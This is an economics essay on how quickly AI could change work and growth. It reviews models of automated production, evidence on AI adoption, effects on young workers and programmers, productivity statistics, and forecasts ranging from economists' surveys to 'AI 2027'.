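Binder uses input-output tables, in which the American government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He works out from them how long a fully automated economy would need to produce a second copy of everything it uses, including robots, chips and power stations. He finds that it would take about a year if owners reinvest all the output, and well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If half the output went to people instead, the economy would double every 20 months.

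The present economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and an extra factory is useless without workers to run it. Binder assumes that AI can do everything people can, including control robots, but that there is no new science. Even then, the first doublings would be slow, with electricity output taking about four years to double and another two to double again.

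Binder has a good answer to Baumol. Making machines with machines doesn't require babysitters, lawyers or singers, so expensive human services wouldn't slow it down. But this answer works because he measures physical output rather than GDP. Production of steel and robots could multiply while GDP rose much less, because their prices would collapse. For tasks that machines can't do, he reasons like Erdil and Besiroglu. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task until production had grown about 20-fold.

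Robot production today is a long way from that economy. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The parts closest to limiting production are precision gears for the joints, and the world's current output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand soared at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Even at 10 million a year, making a billion robots would take a century.

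These forecasts assume that human engineers and workers run the expansion and leave out robots that build robots, so they describe the start of Binder's boom better than its later stages. But the start could take years. During the Second World War, even with government money and great urgency, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

Some people point out that fruit fly populations double in days. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* accepts this as proof that physical things can multiply very fast but calls it weak evidence about AI. Fruit flies find their food ready-made, whereas a robot factory needs mines, power lines and thousands of different parts.

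### Which assumptions separate the forecasts

| Forecast | How much AI automates | Other important assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% of tasks within ten years | A saving of about 14% on each | At most 0.66% more productivity after ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | More tasks each year, at about the historical pace | σ = 0.3 | Incomes 13% above trend in 2060 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | More tasks each year, at the computer industry's pace | σ = 0.3 | Growth near 10% a year by 2040 |
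| Erdil and Besiroglu | Most or all tasks | AI workers cheap enough to build in large numbers | Even odds of 30% annual growth this century |
| Binder | All physical production | Owners reinvest most of the output | Physical output doubling every year or two |

The forecasts differ most in how many tasks AI takes over and how soon. Whether output can grow at 30% a year depends on the last few tasks, many of them physical. Even if the optimists are right, growth could stay modest for years, because the largest gains come when the last bottlenecks disappear. Erdil and Besiroglu find that the large gains come late when machines take over tasks at a constant rate, and Jones expects the same timing. A few years of ordinary growth would therefore be poor evidence against a later acceleration.

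Much could change even if growth stayed slow. The clearest precedent is American farming, where workers left the land for decades while income per person kept growing at its usual pace. Coey (2025) argues that cost disease can hold down total growth while AI transforms large sectors and raises living standards. Jones adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system.

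## Is AI changing work and output faster than computers and the internet did?

Americans have taken up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet, but AI has not yet changed the mix of jobs or the growth of productivity noticeably faster than those technologies did. Young people in some office occupations seem to find it harder to get hired, and AI may be one reason. All this evidence comes from the first four years after ChatGPT's release, when even a very fast transition might barely show up in national statistics.

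### Many users, few hours

The best record of how quickly AI has spread is a quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, which follows the timing and core questions of the government's monthly labour force survey. Respondents with a job say whether they use generative AI for work and whether they use it outside work, while those without a job say whether they use it at all. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, Bick, Blandin and Deming count anyone who answers yes as a user. By that measure, 44.6% of working-age adults used generative AI in the third quarter of 2024 and 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026.

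If everyone eventually uses AI, those figures imply a logistic growth rate r of about 0.4, which would take use from 10% to 90% of adults in about 11 years. The same assumption gave 17 years for use at work.

The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) measures each technology's adoption from its first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022. It reported that nearly 40% of adults used AI within two years, a level that the internet took about five years to reach and the PC about twelve. The current series puts AI use in that quarter five percentage points higher, so AI's early lead was, if anything, larger than first reported.

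The working paper *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) concludes that by late 2024 AI had spread at work only as fast as the PC had. AI has probably pulled ahead since then, because it reached 45% of workers within three and a half years of ChatGPT's release, while computers took about twelve years from the release of the IBM PC to reach the same share.

Surveys disagree about whether AI use at work is still rising. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* compares three of them. Two, including the one by Bick and colleagues, show it rising towards 50%, while the third shows a decrease.

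Most people who use AI don't use it much. Nearly 90% of users open it every week, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, but only about a quarter, or roughly 15% of working-age adults, use it every day. In late 2024, AI assisted between 1 and 7% of all work hours in the United States. Workers said it saved time equal to 1.4% of total hours, or about 34 minutes in a 40-hour week averaged over all workers, including those who didn't use it. These figures are two years old and mostly predate AI agents, so they are probably too low now.

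### Why an AI user is not like a computer user

When an office worker had a computer in 1985, it was usually because their employer had spent thousands of dollars on it, often for a particular job such as typing or bookkeeping. The number of computer users was therefore a rough measure of how much firms had invested in changing their work. Today a worker who opens a free chatbot in a browser counts as an AI user, even if their employer has spent nothing and doesn't know.

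In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, researchers from Brookings and the Budget Lab at Yale accept that access to AI is almost instantaneous. But they found little correlation between the occupations where AI could save the most time and those where people actually used Claude, with coding dominating use. Lawyers, bankers and doctors have to worry about privacy and liability, while a freelance editor can simply start using AI.

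The researchers also suspect that other uses of AI matter more for jobs than chatbots do. In about half of conversations with the Claude chatbot, people wanted help with their own work. Businesses that connected Claude to their software used it to automate the task in 77% of cases. Surveys of individuals count chatbot use well but may miss much of this business use.

Business leaders expect few more firms to start using AI over the next three years. Between May and July 2026, senior executives in seven countries, including the United States, Britain and Germany, reported their firms' current and expected use of AI. On balance, only 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports. In most of the countries, firms expected their use of generative AI to fall. Executives may be bad at predicting this, and firms could use fewer kinds of AI much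 more heavily. But if they are roughly right, nearly all the firms that will adopt AI have already done so, and most further change will have to come from firms using it more heavily and reorganising.

### The mix of jobs

If AI were replacing workers in large numbers, the share of people working in jobs it can do should be falling. Researchers at Yale and Brookings compared how much the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with how much it changed in similar periods after the arrival of computers in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s.

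The mix of jobs had changed slightly faster than in the earlier periods, but the faster change began before ChatGPT came out. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had hardly moved. The share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs had not risen either, though it would have if AI were putting many people out of work. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) attributed that year's weak hiring mainly to slow demand, inflation and restructuring.

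Later updates reached the same conclusion. In early 2026 the Budget Lab found that people who had lost jobs highly exposed to AI were not staying unemployed longer than before (reported in Rogelberg, *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*, 2026). The analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between measures of AI use and employment or unemployment (reported in EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026).

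This is good evidence against the claim that AI has already caused mass displacement. It is weaker evidence that AI is an ordinary technology, because the mix of jobs changed slowly by historical standards as computers and the internet spread. AI would stand out after three or four years only if it affected jobs much sooner after its release than they did. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab, told Fortune that the next big test would be a recession, when firms under pressure to cut costs have more reason to adopt AI quickly.

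The method could also miss effects on small groups. The researchers say it would clearly detect a large disruption but overlook a small one. If a software company stopped hiring graduates but kept its experienced programmers, the national mix of occupations would barely change.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for smaller disruptions to employment in the records of ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), they reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to the least exposed. Brynjolfsson is also an organiser of "We Must Act Now".

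*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026; August version) follows a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in total, month by month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three grew by about 10%. By June 2026, the two most exposed groups therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than they would have had if they had grown as fast as the others. There was no comparable gap among workers over 30.

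The published figures of 13% and 16% adjust for changes at individual firms, but the later 19% does not, so the three can't be read as a steady acceleration. By the newer measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and grew four points over the next 11 months.

The details of the decline are consistent with AI being a cause. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but no more of their existing young workers left or were let go. Employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, and it is flat or rising where they use Claude mainly as an aid. It also fell most in the states where people use Claude most, although those states may differ in other ways.

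Several other things happened around 2022. Interest rates rose sharply, technology firms stopped a pandemic hiring boom, and many offices kept remote work, which may make it harder to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed occupations while adjusting for other differences between them:

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
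|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Suitability for remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 (not statistically significant) |

Leaving out technology firms makes little difference to the result either. Adjusting for education, however, halves the gap. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their studies during the pandemic. But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from books. None of the least exposed occupations has more than 35% graduates, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI from other problems affecting graduates.

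The most exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic. They gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss, complete by late 2022, only reversed the boom. The other 17 came after ChatGPT's release and left young workers well below where they stood in 2018 and 2019.

A more serious problem is that the employment gap for young workers is much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the ADP data but only about two in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Both sources show a gap of more than 20 points in professional services, information and finance. Nearly all the difference between them comes from schools, hospitals and public administration. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson,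 Chandar and Chen (2026) attribute part of this difference to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. They stress that their own figures describe a pattern and do not establish its cause.

The fall in young people's white-collar employment is therefore probably real, but nobody knows how much of it AI caused. It also doesn't contradict the Yale result. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in exposed jobs. A 19% shortfall in those exposed jobs comes to about 1% of all the jobs in the sample.

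Government records provide some support. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, sorts new graduates by what they studied rather than by the jobs they hold. For those with the most exposed degrees, employment was initially 5 percentage points lower and earnings were 13% lower. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors, which a comparison of pay within each kind of job would miss. This could partly explain why base pay hardly changed in the payroll study.

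### Programmers and office workers

An effect of AI on a whole occupation should appear first in programming, since people use AI for it more than for almost any other work. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), by two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, uses the government's household survey to track occupations in which programming is an important skill. These occupations employ about 3.7% of American workers. Their employment grew by 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 1% a year afterwards.

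Some of the slowdown could have come from the industries that employ programmers rather than from anything specific to programming. To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculated how fast programming jobs would have grown if they had kept a constant share of employment in each industry:

expected growth = Σ (share of programmers who work in industry i) × (growth of industry i)

If half of all programmers worked in software, which grew by 4%, and half in banking, which grew by 2%, the expected growth in programming jobs would be 3%. Any difference between expected and actual growth is specific to the occupation. Before the pandemic, the two matched closely for programming jobs. After ChatGPT launched, programming jobs grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than expected. The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds* reports a gap of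 roughly 500,000 jobs over three years.

This method rules out a general slump in technology as the whole explanation, but not a correction after employers in many industries hired too many programmers. The number of programming jobs is still fairly close to its 2016–2019 trend. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the study also can't capture programmers who left to work for themselves.

Software output has kept growing while hiring has slowed. According to TPRI (2026), a technology policy research group at Boston University, output per software developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. The number of developers also kept rising. Three years is a short period, but the two studies together suggest that firms now need fewer new programmers for each increase in output. Whether total employment eventually falls depends on how much more software people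 want as it gets cheaper.

Employment in a wider group, white-collar jobs, has also fallen below its earlier trend. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, projected white-collar employment forward from its 2005 to 2019 growth and compared the projection with actual employment. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than projected. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. As in the ADP data, the main change was less hiring rather than more layoffs.

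This is the weakest of the studies as evidence about AI. A trend line can show that jobs are missing but not why, and the report lists higher interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring as possible causes. White-collar employment began to fall only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised around it. The data on job postings are stronger evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8% below its average since 2021, while across the whole economy it hardly changed.

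Employers' explanations for layoffs are even less reliable. They cited AI for 116,175 announced job cuts in the first eight months of 2026, about 22% of all announced cuts, according to Business Today's *US jobs paradox* (2026). The share was 4.5% in the first eleven months of 2025. AI's role in layoffs may have grown that much, but chief executives also look better if they blame AI than if they admit they hired too many people. American employers lay off about 1.6 million workers every month, so the cuts they attributed to AI were roughly 1% of all layoffs.

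### Output, and where it comes from

John Cochrane objected to the statement "We Must Act Now" by saying, "You see AI everywhere, except in productivity and labor statistics," which echoes Solow's 1987 remark about computers. In *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, Basharzad (2026) quotes Cochrane and argues that the effects predicted in "We Must Act Now" should already be visible in both sets of statistics.

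Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output rose at a rate of 3.7%, and hours worked hardly rose. But quarterly figures jump around, and officials often revise them. Government statisticians had just raised the second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the growth over a full year, which is a better guide. The first two rows of the table are the estimates Crafts used for the computer boom.

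| Period | Growth in US labour productivity (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1991–95 | 1.5 |
| 1996–2001 | 2.4 |
| 2007–19 | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

Cochrane is right that AI does not stand out in the productivity figures. Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but that period includes three years before ChatGPT. Growth in the latest year was no faster than the average since 2019, and slower than during the computer boom of the late 1990s.

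AI's effect on the economy so far may come as much from building it as from using it. When a company builds a data centre, the construction counts as output immediately, even if the centre is never put to useful work. Imported chips add nothing on balance, because statisticians subtract imports from output. Official productivity figures do not separate AI investment from the gains of firms that use AI, so they do not show how much of recent growth comes from that investment. The euro area has the same problem as the United States. EconoTimes reports that digital investment there reached an estimated 3.3% of GDP in the first half of 2026, and that Philip Lane of the European Central Bank thinks AI spending is supporting growth while its effect on productivity remains uncertain.

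There are two rough ways to estimate the productivity gains from AI use alone. The first relies on workers' own reports of time saved. If AI saved 1.4% of all work hours by late 2024, and people turned all of that time into extra output, it added about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth over its first two years. The second multiplies the share of work hours that AI assisted, 1 to 7%, by the typical improvement in experiments, about 25%. This gives a total gain of 0.25 to 1.75%, or about 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points a year.

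These estimates are similar to the OECD's, which put the potential gain at 0.2 to 0.6 points a year. They are probably too high for the period they cover, since someone who finishes a report half an hour early may go home instead of doing more work. Even so, they show that AI could already be useful without being noticeable in the national figures.

Basharzad's stronger claim, that the effects should be visible by now, doesn't follow. The statement's signatories were writing about what AI may become over the next ten years, and with computers, productivity growth picked up only nine years after Solow's remark. But people who expect a fast transition can't use this reply forever, because the productivity J-curve can explain a missing effect in any year. If AI takes effect much faster than computers did, the delay should be much shorter too.

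### What a fast transition would look like by now

Some of these measures would look much the same in 2026 whether the transition takes ten years or forty, but others should already have started to differ between the two cases.

| Measure | Early in a fast transition | Early in a slow transition | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use AI | Rise quickly | Can also rise quickly, because access is easy | 62%, up 17 points in less than two years |
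| Work hours that AI assists | Multiply within a few years | Grow gradually | 1–7% in late 2024 |
| Hiring in exposed jobs | Falls for beginners, then for experienced workers | Falls for a few groups and may recover | Lower for young workers only |
| Mix of occupations | Soon changes faster than in the 1980s and 1990s | Changes at about the same pace | No clear effect of AI |
| Labour productivity | Changes little or even dips, then speeds up sharply | Changes little for a decade or more | 2.1% a year, about the average since 2019 |

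The number of users is the most commonly cited evidence for a fast transition, but it is the least useful measure for judging how long the transition will take. Productivity, which sceptics cite most often, is not much more useful at this stage. The number of AI-assisted work hours would be more informative, but the best public estimate is two years old, and its upper bound is seven times its lower bound. Hiring is the only measure that already suggests a fast transition, and only if AI turns out to be the main cause of the gap among young workers. The lack of a similar gap among experienced workers suggests a slower one.

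Even a fast AI transition might have raised productivity only slightly so far. Suppose AI will eventually raise output per hour by 30%, along a logistic curve on which about 1% of that gain had arrived when ChatGPT came out. In the fast case, half the gain arrives within eight years, and in the slow case within twenty. From 2023 to 2026, AI would have added about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the fast case and 0.1 in the slow one. That gap is smaller than the difference in productivity growth between the last two business cycles, so nobody could reliably detect it in the official figures. In 2027 and 2028, however, AI would add about 2.2 points a year in the fast case and 0.2 in the slow one, a gap that would be easy to detect.

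## How fast do forecasters expect the change to be?

The typical economist expects AI to be much more capable by 2030 but expects the American economy to grow at about its usual pace. Some AI researchers think the economy could nearly double every year in the 2030s. The two groups disagree about when very capable AI will arrive, and at least as much about what would happen after it does.

### What economists expect

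*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of how fast economists expect the change to be. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours to complete on average.

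*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter summary from the Forecasting Research Institute, calls the respondents "leading economists". But only two of the 69 came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists the researchers had invited. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the survey.

Karger and colleagues separated AI's abilities from its effects by describing three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that would take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid one, it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, but nobody had to be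 using AI for that task yet.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%. Respondents then forecast the economy, first overall and then on the assumption that each scenario came true. These are some of the medians for the United States:

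| Forecast | Recent figure | 2030 | 2030, rapid scenario | 2050 | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, economists | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Annual GDP growth, AI experts | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work, economists | 63% | 61% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| Work hours that AI assists, economists | 3% | 10% | 24% | 40% | 62% |

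Most official and private forecasters expected growth of about 2% a year to 2030, so the economists were slightly more optimistic. The economists also expected a smaller share of adults to work, partly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues compared the slow and rapid scenarios and estimate that rapid progress in AI would by itself reduce the labour force by about 10 million people by 2050. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The median economist expected 6% in 2030, even in the rapid scenario.

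The median economist expects heavy use of AI that outperforms people at most tasks to spread more slowly than electric motors did once factory owners began to rebuild. The median forecast is that AI will assist 24% of work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050, which implies a logistic growth rate r of about 0.08 if AI eventually assists all work. Electricity's share of American factory power grew at an r of about 0.13 in the 1920s. If AI's share of work hours levels off below 100%, the implied r is higher. Superforecasters were more cautious than economists, expecting AI to assist only 33% of hours in 2050 in the rapid scenario.

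In their written explanations, economists most often cited the decades that passed before electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity. But they were quite uncertain, and in the rapid scenario the median economist gave a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would exceed 7% a year.

Tom Cunningham, later an organiser of "We Must Act Now", argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree more about what capable AI would do to the economy. The middle half of economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of between 7% and 20%. Economists thought this scenario would raise growth by only about one percentage point, so a rough calculation from their medians shows that moving from 7% to 20% adds only about 0.15 points to expected growth in the late 2040s. AI experts nearly agreed with economists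 about AI's progress, but their growth forecast for the rapid scenario was 1.8 points higher.

One weakness of this result is that the scenarios describe AI in 2030, while the largest differences are in the forecasts for 2050. Two people who agree about AI in 2030 may imagine very different AI in 2045, and Karger and colleagues would count that difference as a disagreement about economics.

### "AI 2027" and its revisions

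The most widely read account of a fast transition is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and soon surpasses people at everything. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, runs the AI Futures Project, which published the story. Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record.

The team considered 2027 plausible, but their own median forecasts were later. Several newspapers nevertheless treated 2027 as the team's prediction. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists when Lifland and Kokotajlo had expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row adds a later revision.

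| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when "AI 2027" came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later during 2025, when progress seemed slower than in its scenario. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them about a year and a half earlier because coding agents had improved faster than the group expected.

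The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), moved the dates slightly earlier again. It also includes a simple way to predict when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code:

months until then = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is how many times faster AI makes programmers today, U is the speed-up at which the company would make that choice, and d is the number of months in which the gain (u − 1) doubles. Kokotajlo estimates that u is 2, U is 20 and d is 5. The gain then has to grow 19-fold, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. That puts the date at about May 2028. If the gain doubles every ten months instead, the date is early 2030. If it doubles every five months but AI makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast today, the date is mid-2029. Kokotajlo based his figures partly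 on Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity, which probably overstate the gain.

The team also assumed in its forecasts that AI will develop as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Any delays from regulation or a major accident would therefore make these dates later.

Kokotajlo expects much larger economic effects than the economists do. In July 2026 his team published "AI 2040: Plan A", a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI down together. According to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the economy in this slower world still grows about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. The team gives such a deal a 5–20% chance, so these figures are not a prediction, but they show how much the team thinks expert-level AI could do. By contrast, the median economist expects more than half of adults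 to be working or looking for work in 2050, even in the rapid scenario.

### What both sides agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread over decades, wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with three of the "AI 2027" team. Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper, and can learn and adapt to new situations. Until then, they expect industries to hand over tasks gradually as they come to trust the systems. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years, the result would not be normal at all.

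The two sides even give similar timelines for the effects of today's AI. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if AI stopped improving now, it would still cause a change on the scale of the internet over 20 years. Narayanan expects people to take about that long to remove the barriers to using it.

Forecasters disagree about whether strong AGI is close. The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years, after AI takes over AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because AI would have to learn from use in the real world. They therefore think slow adoption delays both the arrival of strong AGI and its effects, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project also rejects the idea that very capable AI would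 spread slowly.

The joint essay followed a two-day workshop where some of its writers looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Both sides thought the world would probably look much the same in early 2029 as it did in 2025. They also thought AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently, a prediction that already looks too cautious for mathematics. Ordinary productivity growth in 2027 and 2028 would therefore be evidence against a fast transition driven by today's kind of AI, but would not refute "AI 2027".

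### Where the forecasters part

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has made one of the boldest forecasts. At Stanford in June 2026, he said AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster (McDowell, 2026). In The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he describes this as "unfolding over a decade instead of a century" and sees a very good chance of AGI within five years.

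That would mean a hundred times as much change per year. Hassabis doesn't say how he measures impact, so nobody can check the figure. His company is also trying to build AGI. His claim shows how large a change the head of a leading laboratory thinks possible, but it is not a forecast in the same sense as the survey's.

| Forecaster | When very capable AI arrives | Delay before large effects | Size of the effects |
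|---|---|---|---|
| Typical economist in the survey | 14% chance by 2030 | Decades | Growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, even in the rapid scenario |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Too far off to plan for | About two decades, even for today's AI | Comparable to the Industrial Revolution |
| Kokotajlo | AI research fully automated by the end of 2028 | A few years | An economy that could nearly double each year |
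| Hassabis | Probably within five years | Unfolds over about a decade | Ten times the Industrial Revolution |

### Same date, different effects

Suppose Anna and Ben both expect AI in 2031 that can do almost any office job as well as a person. Both think it will eventually double output per hour. Anna expects this to take ten years, because AI will help firms to reorganise and new firms will replace slow ones. Ben expects it to take thirty, because people will need that long to agree on new rules and build what AI designs. They therefore expect the change to be complete in 2041 and 2061. Leaving aside all other growth, their forecasts of output per hour look like this:

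| Year | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 100 | 100 |
| 2036 | 141 | 112 |
| 2041 | 200 | 126 |
| 2061 | 200 | 200 |

AI adds 7.2% a year to output per hour in Anna's forecast and 2.3% in Ben's. Ben's figure is close to what the survey's economists expected from rapid progress. Their median forecast for productivity growth in 2050 was 4% in the rapid scenario and 2% in the slow one, a difference of 2 percentage points.

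If a breakthrough brings the AI forward to 2028, Anna's date becomes 2038 and Ben's 2058, still twenty years apart. News from AI laboratories moves both forecasts equally, so it can't settle the argument. The first few years after the AI arrives probably could, because Anna expects output per hour to be 41% higher after five years, while Ben expects only 12%.

### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated what AI would be able to do. In 2022 Lifland wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on two standard tests of AI. AI researchers surveyed that year gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the next survey, a year later, researchers gave even odds of this happening by 2047.

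Some forecasts of fast progress have held up well. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls garbled in places but basically reasonable. The post's author helped write "AI 2027", so he is not a neutral judge. Anthropic's forecast of AGI by early 2027 will soon provide a better test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects that forecast to be clearly disproved by mid-2027. But it also said AI might speed up research engineering at leading companies about twofold by early 2027, and Thomas Kwa estimates that the speedup had already roughly reached that level by mid-2026.

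Predictions of when AI would change whole industries have more often been too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. AI has become good at finding many kinds of abnormality, but American hospitals now have more radiologists than in 2016 and struggle to hire enough. Reading scans is only part of the job, and someone still has to take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton later said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

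Also in 2016, Ford announced that it would have driverless cars carrying passengers in large numbers by 2021. It closed its driverless-car venture in 2022. Other companies' driverless taxis now operate in several American cities, but people still do nearly all the driving. This is weaker evidence of slow adoption than the radiology example, because for years the cars weren't good enough.

The same pattern appears in the August 2026 self-assessment of "AI 2027". It estimated that real progress was running at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and rated the scenario's account of AI taking over coding in early 2026 as very accurate. The scenario's largest error was in how much attention the public would pay to AI. It also predicted that China would merge its AI companies' efforts by mid-2026, but the assessment found no sign that this had happened.

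This record is a reason to expect capable AI somewhat sooner than surveys of experts suggest, and to expect it to take longer to change an industry than AI companies say. Neither adjustment should be large, because the cases are few and people remember bold predictions that failed better than dull ones that came true. The tools in hospitals and cars were also narrow, while Anna and Ben disagree about AI that could do the rest of the radiologist's job and help the hospital reorganise. Nobody has a track record of predicting how fast that kind of AI spreads. Driverless cars and AI radiology are already at least five years behind the boldest predictions, and neither transition is complete, which is a good reason to add five or ten years to a confident prediction about an industry. But it doesn't show that Ben's thirty years are more likely than Anna's ten.

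## What happens when change outruns people's ability to adapt?

Anna and Ben, the two imaginary forecasters, both expect AI to double output per hour, Anna in ten years and Ben in thirty. The economy ends up equally productive either way, but the faster change Anna expects would probably hurt more people. People adapt to a new technology by retiring, learning other work and changing the rules, all of which take years however fast the technology arrives.

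### Half an occupation in five years

Suppose an occupation has 100 workers. Each year, 3% of those who remain retire or leave for other work, and employers don't replace them. The occupation shrinks by half in about 23 years without any dismissals. If it has to shrink by half in five years, only 14 people will have left by then, and another 36 must move to other work or lose their jobs.

As a share of the original workforce, the people who must move are

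(1 − d)^T − (1 − c)

Here d is the share of the remaining workers who leave each year, T is the number of years, and c is the share of jobs that disappear. With d at 3% and c at 50%, the results are:

| Years to halve | Workers who leave anyway | Workers who must move or lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 36 |
| 10 | 26 | 24 |
| 15 | 37 | 13 |
| 23 | 50 | 0 |

Turnover also matters a great deal. If 10% of workers left each year, 41 would be gone after five years and only nine would have to move. Jobs that people hold briefly when they are young can therefore disappear quickly with few dismissals.

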